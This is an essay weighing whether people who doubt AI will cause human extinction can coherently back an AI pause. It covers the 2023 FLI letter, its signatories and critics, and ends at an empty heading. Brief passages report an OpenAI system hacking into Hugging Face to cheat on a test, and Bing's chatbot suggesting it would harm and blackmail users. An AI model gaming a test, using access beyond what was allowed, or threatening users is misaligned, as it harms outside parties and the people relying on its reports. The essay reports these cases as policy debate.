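# Backing an AI pause without expecting human extinction: is the position coherent?

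## The 2023 pause letter and why people signed it

An AI pause is a temporary halt to the training or release of the most capable AI systems. The idea reached a mass audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their largest models for at least six months. Many readers took the letter as a warning about extinction risk, the chance that AI kills all humans, but some signatories did not expect extinction. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and emeritus professor at New York University, signed it even though he doubted that AI would wipe out humanity. People have argued ever since over whether that position is coherent, and whether people who want a pause for such different reasons can sensibly campaign together. The argument now extends to the 2026 proposal for a US ban on superintelligence, AI that far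 outperforms humans at essentially all intellectual tasks.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, shortly after OpenAI launched GPT-4, then its newest language model. It made the fairly narrow request that all AI labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key players. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.

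The letter called for a pause on training. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) explained that systems already on the market could stay there and that most AI research could continue. The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", but the FAQ suggested the amount of computation in a training run as a rough proxy, so a pause might apply to runs above some threshold.

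The letter lists the dangers as questions: should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones, build nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber, outsmart and replace us, or risk losing control of our civilisation? Propaganda and job losses require little more than the kind of system companies were already selling in 2023. The worries about being replaced and losing control make more sense if one expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The word "extinction" doesn't appear in the letter, though the phrase "replace us" comes close to it.

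FLI wanted labs and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors and strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers would turn from building bigger models to making existing ones more accurate, interpretable, robust and aligned (reliably doing what people intend). Developers would also work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell real material from synthetic, liability for harm, public funding for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption. A footnote in the letter listed human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics as precedents for holding back a technology.

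The letter was vague about what someone would have to show or do before the pause could end. It set a minimum of six months. It also set a standard that labs should develop powerful systems only once there is well-justified confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, but it did not connect this standard to the six months. A reader could take the letter as asking for a six-month pause, or for a halt until somebody proves safety, which might take decades. FLI conceded in the FAQ that the governance work would take longer than six months.

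### Who drafted it, and for whom

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* identified the foundation of Elon Musk, who also signed the letter, as a major donor. According to FLI, its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits and with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio, founder of the Mila research institute in Quebec, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. Someone shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and pranksters or malicious users added the names of people who had never signed, which FLI had to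 remove.

That episode helps explain why published signature counts disagree so much. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, when the letter became public. Two days later Reuters counted more than 1,800, while on the very same day Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, claimed over 30,000. The The Brussels Times' *More than 12,000 signatories call for slowing down the development of AI* report supplies the missing piece: about 50,000 people had submitted signatures, and FLI had so far authenticated only about a quarter of them. On its open letters, the Future of Life Institute puts every name it publishes through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a vetting team. The published total reached 27,565 on 5 May 2023, and by August 2026 the Future of Life Institute showed 31,810 on the letter's page. So the 50,000 that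 some sources give is the raw number of submissions, and the 30,000 or so in others is what survived checking. (The newsletter's early 30,000 was probably a raw count too, given how few names FLI had published by then.)

There is some reason to think FLI meant to attract people with different worries. The letter's first footnote cites both *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The two works come from camps that often quarrel. The AI ethics camp gives priority to present harms, such as bias, exploited labour and concentrated corporate power, while the AI safety camp gives priority to loss of control over advanced AI, including the risk of extinction. When recruiting further signatures, Akhil led with bias, misinformation, intellectual property theft and damage to labour markets, and raised AGI only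 afterwards. The FAQ also has an entry for readers who think AGI is hype. The answer begins "That's OK" and goes on to discuss misuse by malicious actors and harm to ordinary consumers.

This evidence doesn't establish what the drafters intended. FLI wrote the FAQ after the letter had drawn criticism, partly from researchers whose work it had cited, so the FAQ's welcome to sceptics may be damage control. Tegmark gave the clearest statement of purpose in an interview six months later. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that his "key goal" was to make the conversation legitimate, because people with pent-up anxiety about AI feared being branded Luddites. He added that he had never expected an immediate pause. His goal is a reason to want many signatures and is consistent with a broad appeal, but it doesn't show a plan to unite people with different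 fears. The FAQ, the newsletter and this interview contain no statement that FLI worded the letter with such a plan in mind.

### What early signatories told two MIT students

The best evidence on why people signed comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper that two MIT students wrote for a course in the spring of 2023. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, plus nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions, some through online questionnaires, and they spoke in person with 21 people. Respondents included retired academics, law professors and chief executives, and the interviewees came from five continents.

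Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause on training large models when they signed, and some thought a pause was not the right step. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed really expected one. A large majority reportedly also did not share the apocalyptic view they saw in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he said he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University also signed, although he thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

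Signatories saw signing as a way to get attention. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market. Baeza-Yates expected its well-known signatories to give it public impact. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, wanted to reach regulators because he thought they would bring about change and a thousand signatures alone would not. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, saw the letter as cover for companies that wanted to be cautious but feared losing ground to rivals. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, described signing as weighing up a document one does not fully agree with and finding that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

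These signatories worried mostly about more immediate harms than extinction. Struckman and Kupiec heard concerns about misinformation, scams with cloned voices, emotional attachment to chatbots, military use and job losses. Winfield was angry that content moderators are badly paid and get no psychological support. He and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, complained that AI companies ignore ordinary engineering caution. Barto pointed out that a civil engineer with a new kind of bridge doesn't just build it and let the public try it. Several feared that a handful of firms would become more powerful than most states. But some in the sample did take extinction risk seriously. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind.

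The study is weak evidence about proportions. Its 37 participants are about a tenth of one percent of the names FLI eventually published. They were early signatories, whom FLI had often approached personally, and MIT is overrepresented among them. About three quarters of the people emailed did not contribute, and people with a complicated reason for signing may be keener to explain themselves than people who simply agreed. The phrase "large majority" is also less precise than it sounds. Neither questionnaire in the paper's appendix includes a question about how likely extinction is, so the claim rests on the researchers' reading of conversations and free-text answers, and they attach no number to it. The study does show that there were some signatories like Marcus, including senior computer scientists who had read the letter closely enough to object to most of it. It also shows that a number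 of signatories did not much want the pause itself, which a debate about extinction tends to miss.

### Bengio's reasons, in April and later

Yoshua Bengio's case is more telling than most because he helped draft the letter and twice in 2023 wrote down his reasons for signing it. In April, he explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but machines could now converse well enough to pass for people. Somebody could use that ability to manipulate public opinion, and still more powerful tools could concentrate power in a few individuals, companies or countries, which he regarded as a danger to democracy, global security and the working of markets. He thought the competition that ChatGPT had set off was pushing companies to abandon transparency. He saw only a "slim" hope of persuading the technology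 giants to slow down, but suspected that many people inside them would welcome rules that stopped the least careful firm from getting ahead.

Bengio put little emphasis on extinction. He denied that the letter claimed GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, and thought the likely danger was what malicious or careless humans might do with such tools. He mentioned AI systems that act against their makers' aims as a longer-term risk worth studying. He also distanced himself from much of the writing on "long-termism", the view that the far future should weigh very heavily in what we do now. He weighed each risk by its size and probability, and noted that more distant risks are less certain. He also held that signing an open letter on a specific subject does not bind anyone to the other signatories' opinions.

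By the summer his emphasis had moved. In July Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human levels of broad competence, which they had once put decades or centuries away. Soon afterwards, in the essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he put human-level AI 5 to 20 years off, with 90% confidence. After reading more about AI safety, he had concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable, and he now wanted to guard against loss of control and existential risk as well as misuse on the scale of nuclear war. But his account of why he signed in March still centred on what bad actors might do to democracy, public safety and national security.

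This change is consistent with the rule he gave in April, though emotionally it seems to have been a conversion. Someone who discounts a danger because it is distant and uncertain should worry about it more after coming to believe it may be only a few years away. He still supported slowing down after his reason for it changed, and Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) listed him among the signers of FLI's later call to prohibit superintelligence.

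### Three questions to keep apart

Critics of the letter's odd mix of signatories have tended to conflate several complaints. One is about whether a person can consistently think extinction unlikely and still want a pause. That depends on whether the person has another reason strong enough to outweigh the downsides of stopping, not on anyone else's motives.

A person can pass that test and still demand a pause that doesn't serve their reason for wanting one. Vardi feared a wave of better phishing emails, but said of public access to models like GPT-4 that the "horse has already left the stable". A halt to training GPT-4's successors would leave GPT-4 available. It might keep the problem from getting worse or give regulators time, but someone has to make that argument. Koppel does not think systems more powerful than GPT-4 are safe to develop at all, so six months is a very short pause for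 his purposes.

The signatories formed a mixed-motive coalition, a group of people who make the same demand for different reasons. Such a group can fall apart even if each member is consistent and the demand serves all of them for now. Perilli signed the same letter as Koppel, but Struckman and Kupiec report that he does not want OpenAI, or any other company, to stop what it is doing; he wants outsiders to be able to scrutinise the data and the training methods. The two men could support the same letter in March 2023 partly because no pause followed, so nobody had to decide when it should end.

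## The case for backing a pause on other grounds

Gary Marcus's case for a pause rests on the claim that a machine does not have to be clever to do great damage. He set it out in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* the day before FLI's letter became public. He thought the danger depends on power rather than intelligence, and that power often comes down to access, so an idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. He thought that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, had little to do with AGI, and he did not expect machines to start rapidly improving themselves any time soon. He worried instead about "mediocre AI", unreliable software that huge numbers of people use and that companies keep connecting to other things.

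Companies were widening that access while Marcus was writing. A start-up called Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool. Europol, the EU's police agency, had warned that criminals could use such models for phishing, fraud, propaganda and terrorism. Marcus thought terrorists with these tools might even set off a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than Covid-19, killing very many people but not all of humanity. He didn't estimate how likely this was. He had mentioned 1% in a tweet, but called it a thought experiment and said nobody has any idea what the real number is, except that it isn't zero.

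The argument would still hold if Marcus were wrong about the limits of language models. If the models keep getting more capable, companies will presumably give them more access, and an unreliable system is more dangerous when it has more ability and access.

### Why he signed a letter he disliked

Marcus had already proposed a pause of his own. After Microsoft's new Bing chatbot suggested in February 2023 that it would harm and blackmail users, Marcus and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, responded with *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?* They asked governments to halt the large-scale deployment of such systems until there was an effective framework for AI safety, while letting controlled research go on. Their model was drug regulation, where a company tries a new medicine on a few people, then on more, and sells it widely only once regulators have seen enough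 evidence that it is safe.

FLI's letter asked for a pause on training instead, and Marcus saw it only after about 30 prominent people had signed the final text. He later said that it was "too hypey" about how near AGI was, that he saw no obvious way to enforce it, and that China might ignore it. Nobody could apply the test of "more powerful than GPT-4", because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size. He signed anyway, without expecting a moratorium, because he wanted a coalition that included people he often disagreed with, such as Musk and Bengio. He had also hoped the AI ethics camp would join, but the *Stochastic Parrots* authors attacked the letter.

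Marcus did believe in part of the demand. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, he explained his endorsement as a call to slow down and work on making AI trustworthy and reliable, the main theme of his 2019 book with Ernest Davis.

In May 2023 many AI company leaders and researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction" from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Marcus did not sign. In an interview published by the Taipei Times in June, he said he was not that concerned about extinction, "at least for now", because the scenarios were not very concrete. He could more easily imagine somebody using AI to wreck financial markets, Americans wrongly blaming Russia, and the quarrel escalating to nuclear war. He also feared that whoever was best at spreading disinformation would win elections.

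These two decisions are consistent. By signing in March, he supported a demand he had his own reasons to back. The May statement contained almost no specific demands, and signing it meant little more than agreeing that extinction is a serious risk.

### What he wanted by September 2026

Three and a half years later Marcus saw much the same dangers but wanted a broader pause. Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, put his probability of doom as low and his probability of dystopia as high. He thinks humans are too widely spread, genetically varied and resilient for machines to kill them all. But he thinks AI-generated pathogens, wars started or escalated by AI disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure could be catastrophic. He sees current machines as too unreliable, not too smart. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could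 lead to deaths*, reported that he warned in October that AI will cost lives and that self-regulation is not enough.

Marcus now wants a pause on "building (or at least deploying)" AI that people cannot trust, whereas in 2023 he wanted to leave research alone. He also wants companies to stop giving such systems access to the internet. He thinks the pause should end when there are better technical and political answers. He opposes a permanent ban, even on superintelligence, which put him at odds with the Sanders-Casar bill in Congress. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he allowed that a temporary pause might have to last for years.

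Marcus's technical condition for ending the pause is weak. He wants the industry either to make language models reliable or to return to deterministic AI, which he says does not get us into trouble. But a deterministic program is only one that always returns the same output for the same input, and that output can be wrong every time. To test for reliability, somebody has to decide how reliable a system must be and at which tasks, and Marcus gives no figure. The drug trials he invoked in 2023 are a better guide, because regulators judge a medicine largely by what it does to patients.

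### A test for the argument

To see whether low odds of extinction undermine the case for a pause, take each harm separately. Multiply the probability that it happens without a pause by the damage it would do, and then by the share of that damage the pause would prevent. A pause is worth backing if

**the sum over all harms of (probability × damage × share prevented) > the cost of delay.**

One drawback of a pause is that people would go without the benefits of new AI in the meantime. Marcus accepts that there are some, and told the Taipei Times that AI not yet invented might help with science, medicine and care of the elderly. Another drawback is that careful developers might lose ground to careless ones.

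Someone who gives extinction a probability of zero can still count the other harms a pause might prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that does 100 units of damage, and that a pause would prevent 20% of that damage. The expected benefit is 0.30 × 100 × 0.20 = 6 units. If delay does 4 units of harm, the pause is worth backing even with no extinction risk. But if the pause prevents only 5% of the damage, the benefit falls to 1.5 units and the same person should oppose it. To break even, the pause must prevent a little over 13% of the damage.

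A second person also sees a 1% chance of extinction and counts extinction as 10,000 units of damage, another invented figure. A pause that removes 5% of that risk is worth 5 units on this count alone, which already outweighs the pause's downsides. So people who fear extinction can support a fairly ineffective pause, while Marcus needs one that works against the harms he has in mind. His position is coherent, but his support depends more on how the pause is designed.

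The formula leaves out a few things. A six-month delay prevents a harm only if somebody uses the time to stop it. A pause should also be better than the other available policies, not just better than doing nothing. And a person could reasonably sign a letter for the attention it would bring, as several early signatories did, even if the pause it asks for would fail the test, but signing for that reason would be a tactic rather than support for a pause.

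### A training pause leaves today's systems running

The most vulnerable part of Marcus's case is the share of harm a pause would prevent. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, criticized the letter on the day it came out, in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, effects on workers and safety are among the main risks of AI, but thought the letter had picked a speculative version of each. They argued that propagandists find it easy to write lies but hard to spread them, and that models good enough to do the writing had been around for a while without prominent cases of misuse. They worried more about people trusting wrong answers. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41. AI companies were using artists' work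 without paying for it, and workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour. Hackers could also attack assistants built on existing models.

A halt to training does nothing about this, because the models are already in use. Kapoor and Narayanan preferred to regulate applications through product safety and consumer protection. They also doubted that anyone could contain the technology. A GPT-3-class model already ran on a 2020 MacBook Air, and they expected new capabilities and risks to come mainly from connecting models to other software.

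Marcus cannot easily dismiss this objection, because he argued that access is what makes mediocre AI dangerous, and a training pause does not restrict access. In the invented example, the expected damage is 30 units (30% of 100). Suppose 24 of those come from systems already in use. A training pause could then save at most 6 units, by averting every harm from systems not yet trained. If it averted half of those harms, the benefit would be 3 units, too little to justify the pause.

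The best reply is that new models can do harm that old ones could not. In 2026 Marcus contrasted language models with search engines and route planners, which have never hacked a website or broken out of a sandbox (a sealed test environment) on their own. Kapoor and Narayanan were right that connecting models to the world would create risks, but those risks have also depended on how skilled the models are. A pause on training could limit that skill, which can matter even to people who don't expect human extinction.

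Time could also help with systems already in use. During the pause, labs could have improved existing models, as called for in the letter, and regulators could have written the product safety rules that Kapoor and Narayanan favour. But the letter could not make anyone do either. The reply therefore works for a training pause that comes with such obligations, and much less well for one without them. Marcus's own proposal of February 2023 suited his reasons better, though it was aimed at new technologies and did not clearly require Microsoft to take down Bing's chatbot.

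### Agreeing on a pause without agreeing on why

Marcus also wanted a coalition, which raises the separate question of whether a group can soundly make one demand for reasons that its members dispute. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks courts routinely do something like this. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, asked how law is possible among people who disagree sharply about liberty, equality and much else. He answered that they can reach incompletely theorized agreements, in which they agree on a result, and usually on some narrow reason for it, and leave their deeper disagreement unresolved. People can support the same law protecting endangered species because they feel an obligation to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because an obscure species might yield a medicine. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, wrote that people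 who disagree about an abstraction usually reach such agreements by moving to something more particular.

Sunstein contrasts this with the "overlapping consensus" of the philosopher John Rawls, who was more interested in how people who disagree about particulars can agree on abstract principles. Sunstein sees his own version as morally valuable as well as convenient. Judges have to decide many cases quickly and keep living with one another, and they show respect by not attacking each other's deepest commitments when a case does not require it.

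A demand to stop training for six months is particular in Sunstein's sense. A plausible narrow reason for it is that companies are building systems they cannot properly control. Marcus called control "the real issue" and found that he shared this worry with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who, unlike Marcus, thinks AGI may be fairly close.

The letter's standard for ending the pause, however, is "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a general phrase that people can accept while disputing what it requires. Sunstein notes that this kind of agreement also occurs when legislators tell an agency to leave "a margin of safety" and let others work out how much. It can cause trouble even in law. Bathaee (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, objected that a court which avoids theory forces a later court to impose its own, and recommended that courts define their rulings with particularity.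 The problem is worse for a pause, because somebody has to decide when to end it.

In 2021, before the pause letter, two AI policy researchers applied Sunstein's idea to the split between the ethics and safety camps. They thought it suited disagreements that nobody will settle soon, on problems that cannot wait. They drew on three historical cases:

- **Recombinant DNA.** Biologists worried about splicing genes from different organisms met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and set shared standards for the research.
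- **Missile defence.** From the 1950s, technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems stuck to concrete policy goals, built links with officials and Soviet scientists, and helped prepare the ground for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.
- **Nanotechnology.** Researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s, most famously in the 2003 debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley. The quarrel left a caricature of the field and may have weakened its influence on policy.

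These cases show that experts can gain from co-operating, but they give weaker support to a coalition whose members have different motives. The opponents of missile defence shared an understanding of nuclear deterrence as well as a desired result. Three selected examples also cannot show how often united communities succeed.

The two researchers admitted that such agreements have limits. They can be brittle, because parties who have not examined their disagreement do not know which change in technology or politics will bring it out. They are also a stopgap, and people who settle early on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have produced a better one. Finally, the parties may agree only on a vague principle such as "responsible AI development", which hides their dispute without committing anyone to act. The researchers' remedy was to tie the agreement to something concrete,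 such as a certification scheme with specified safety tests.

Brittleness looks like the most serious of these for a pause. The researchers' own suggestions included norms for publishing risky research, rules on military AI and steps against disinformation. People can support those measures more or less indefinitely for different reasons, but supporters of a temporary halt will eventually have to agree to restart.

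### What people who fear extinction gain from allies

By contrast, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, takes extinction risk seriously. Three months before FLI's letter, she urged the AI safety camp to consider slowing AI down, an idea that in her experience it had mostly dismissed (*Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace, 2022). She does not argue directly for alliances with people who have other fears, but two of her arguments support such alliances.

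Some people in the AI safety camp feared that if they pushed for slower AI, researchers at AI companies would see it as a betrayal. Grace replied that many people outside the camp also have a stake in the matter, and that some of them could do the pushing. She also argued that opposition can work without being well informed. Ignorant regulators slow things down every day, usually without meaning to, and dislike among people who have no idea how genetic engineering works has held it back. There are many more ways to make something work badly than to make it work well, so she tentatively expects that even poorly aimed efforts would slow AI down.

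This helps people who mainly want delay, but it helps Marcus less. He wants reliability research to speed up while other work stops, and Grace grants that speeding up a specific thing might require understanding it. Allies with only a crude understanding of AI could bring about a pause that doesn't distinguish reliability research from other work.

Alliances may also have drawbacks for the safety camp. A reviewer of Grace's essay thought such alliances were probably a good idea, but worried that complaints about lost jobs, copyright or disinformation would count against many technologies, most of them worth having. The reviewer also found it hard to be in an alliance without starting to confuse their own beliefs with their allies' beliefs.

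### Whether the ethics and safety camps should join forces

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the AI ethics and AI safety camps should be allies. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes a third camp, the accelerationists, who hold that faster AI development does more good than harm. People have proposed alliances between every pair of the three. At a public debate in June 2023, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell teamed up, "somewhat awkwardly", against Bengio and Tegmark. Häggström considers ethics and safety the natural allies because both want caution and accelerationists play down the worries of both.

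Many AI ethicists reply that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from present harms. Häggström points out that this assumes a fixed supply of both. Alarm about advanced AI might instead make people take all of AI's effects more seriously, which would help the ethics camp too. He cites two early studies. Grunewald found that various measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially over the rest of 2023 after extinction risk became a media topic that spring. In Friedrich's experiment, people who had first encountered AI safety concerns became more supportive of tackling AI ethics problems. Häggström admits that neither study settles the matter. GPT-4 came out at about the same time as the letter and might have drawn attention to AI ethics on its own.

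Häggström openly leans towards the safety side. He spends much of the essay arguing that the risk of extinction is real, then speculates about the psychology of ethicists who dismiss it, which is an odd way to seek allies. An incompletely theorized agreement would let both camps skip that argument. His advice to his own side is more useful. He still accepts the case for protecting people who might live thousands or millions of years from now, but would rather not use it in public, since it is simpler to tell people that AI may kill them and their families within years. This replaces an abstract reason with a less abstract one, much as Sunstein recommends.

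He closes with a December 2022 remark by the blogger Scott Alexander. People who want less racist AI now and people who fear "murderbots" in twenty years should be on the same side, Alexander wrote, because the leading companies do not know how to control their AIs. This reason is close to Marcus's, and it supports making companies demonstrate control before they release a system more easily than it supports a halt to training. A biased model harms hardly anyone until people use it, whereas someone who fears an AI takeover may think the danger starts inside the lab.

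## The case against, from three directions

The alliance that Häggström recommended in 2024 had already failed once. Within two days of the letter's publication, prominent people in both the ethics and safety camps had refused to sign it, and opponents of any slowdown were attacking it. Some of these critics objected to the demand for a six-month training pause, some to the reasons given for it, and some to the people making it. The distinction matters because the demand can be sound even if one of the reasons for it is bad or one of its supporters is dubious.

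### The Stochastic Parrots authors

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered the letter on 31 March 2023 through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. They agreed with several of its recommendations. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they pointed out that they had proposed some of these in 2021, including ways to tell real media from synthetic.

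They objected mainly to the reasons. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduced, they explain that talk of powerful digital minds does harm by leading people to imagine a sentient being behind the text. People then trust the output of systems like ChatGPT too readily, and they blame the machine for damage instead of the company that built it. If this is right, signing could do harm. Marcus feared that people would rely on unreliable software, and the document he signed might make them rely on it more.

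The four also refused to treat speed as the main question, because companies build ever larger models for profit and could choose otherwise. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. Mitchell also objected to the letter's backers, telling Reuters that the letter promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI".

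Marcus, in *I am not afraid of robots*, accused DAIR of going "for blood rather than seeking common ground". He called exploitative practices a legitimate and important cause, but not the only one, and said he would not want to live in a world where cancer researchers belittled people working on car safety. He thought Gebru and Bender could hardly want anyone to build GPT-5 after all their criticism of language models, yet they had passed up the chance to oppose it. He imagined libertarians in the technology industry cackling at how well their opponents had divided themselves. McCarty Carino (2023), in *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says*, also noticed that Bender and Marcus worried about many of the same risks.

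Marcus is right that worrying about one harm doesn't require ignoring another. But he had no real answer to the complaint about hype, since he had found the letter too hypey himself and signed anyway. He also assumed a shared goal that the four had not expressed. They wanted companies to be held accountable, and a person can want that without wanting a halt to training. A commenter on his post had the better idea that people who wanted the same six-month pause for other reasons could write their own petitions. That would have let the ethics camp back the demand without endorsing FLI's account of the danger.

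In May 2026, Bender was still calling the companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", as quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a test. That makes talk of powerful systems hard to dismiss as advertising. The four authors' point about responsibility holds up better. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) noted that researchers disliked the system being called "rogue", because it was working towards a goal that people had set.

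### Yudkowsky and the weak first step

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superhuman AI for about twenty years, wrote in TIME on the day the letter became public that he respected the signatories and that a six-month moratorium would be better than none. He refused to sign because he thought FLI had understated the danger and asked for too little.

Yudkowsky expects that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth will die. It took more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. A six-month pause is about a sixtieth of those 30 years. He also thought researchers couldn't learn from a failed first attempt, because it would kill them.

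He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big clusters of chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power that anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improve. They should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. (He added two days later that he did not mean a nuclear first strike.)

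He considered the proposal an improvement but refused to sign it for the sake of honesty. He wrote that people who hear about the danger for the first time and sensibly conclude that nobody should build AGI deserve to know how bad things are, and that nobody should tell them a six-month moratorium will fix it. A signature suggests how large the signer thinks the problem is, as well as which policy they would accept.

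The obvious reply is that a weak first step makes a stronger one more likely. Its value can be written as

**direct benefit + (change in the chance of an adequate halt × value of that halt).**

Yudkowsky sees almost no direct benefit in a six-month pause, so for him its value depends almost entirely on whether it makes a stronger measure more or less likely. It could make one more likely by leaving behind useful tools, such as a register of large computing clusters or inspectors who have learned to check them. It could make one less likely if politicians decide they have dealt with the matter, or if six uneventful months make the campaigners look foolish. This matters less to Marcus, because he would value six months of good work on reliability even if nothing followed.

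The letter did not properly test the reply, because no pause followed. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom". FLI made a much stronger demand in 2025, asking for a prohibition on superintelligence. But *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, published by The Next Web in July 2026, reported that the insiders wanted only to make sure the government would be able to slow AI later. AI had become far more capable since 2023, so we can't confidently attribute either demand to the letter. At least the letter's modest request did not stop FLI from making a bolder one.

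### Aaronson's four questions

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI working on AI safety, found Yudkowsky's position consistent, though he did not share it. He was confused by signatories who belittled GPT and the predictions of apocalypse but still wanted to stop the next model. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he asked them four questions. He supplied the answers a follower of Yudkowsky would give, and a reader, Alexis Hunt, supplied others that don't depend on extinction.

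| Aaronson's question | Answer from extinction risk | Hunt's answer from nearer harms |
|---|---|---|
| Would your reasons have applied to the printing press, radio or the internet? | No. AI could become to us as we are to orangutans. | Yes, to any technology that brings known new ways to do terrible things. |
| Why six months? | It is far too short but better than nothing. | Better 18 months: enough to write rules, short enough to force governments to do it. |
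| When would it be safe to resume? | When we can explain mathematically why AI won't do anything bad. | When regulation covers the dangers we already know about. |
| Did you ridicule GPT until last week? | No, it is impressive, and therefore terrifying. | No. |

Aaronson's last question is aimed at people like Marcus. He argued that if GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too stupid, then GPT-5 should be smarter and safer, and we should hurry up and build it. If critics instead think GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too smart, he argued, they should admit that.

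In *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus denied that he had changed his mind. He still thought language models were unreliable, and he feared them because careless companies were deploying them so widely. This is a good answer, because a better model can do more damage in total even if it makes fewer mistakes. If a model gives harmful advice in 1% of a million conversations, there are 10,000 harmful cases. If its successor halves that rate but has ten times as many conversations, there are 50,000. A more reliable model would also be more useful to propagandists, but this is awkward for Marcus, who wants to end the pause once AI is reliable.

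Aaronson's comparison with the printing press is weaker than it seems. Governments already hold back untested medicines, and biologists have accepted voluntary pauses, as Marcus reminded McCarty Carino. Aaronson also said that a single major human tragedy caused by a generative model might persuade him to back a pause, so he accepts that harm short of extinction could justify one. He and Marcus disagree about whether to wait for such a tragedy before pausing.

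Aaronson's questions about how long a pause should last and when training should restart are more damaging. One academic friend of his, long sceptical of doom, had signed because OpenAI kept making his safety papers obsolete by releasing new models. Aaronson remarked that six months was about right for getting papers into conferences. Marcus gave no better reason for that number. Hunt had reasons for 18 months, but doubted that scaling was the right thing to regulate. If an engineer lets an AI check the plans of a building and it collapses, the law should deal with the engineer's neglect. People worried about nearer harms can answer Aaronson's questions, but their answers support rules on how people use AI at least as much as a pause on training it.

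### Regulate products and leave research alone

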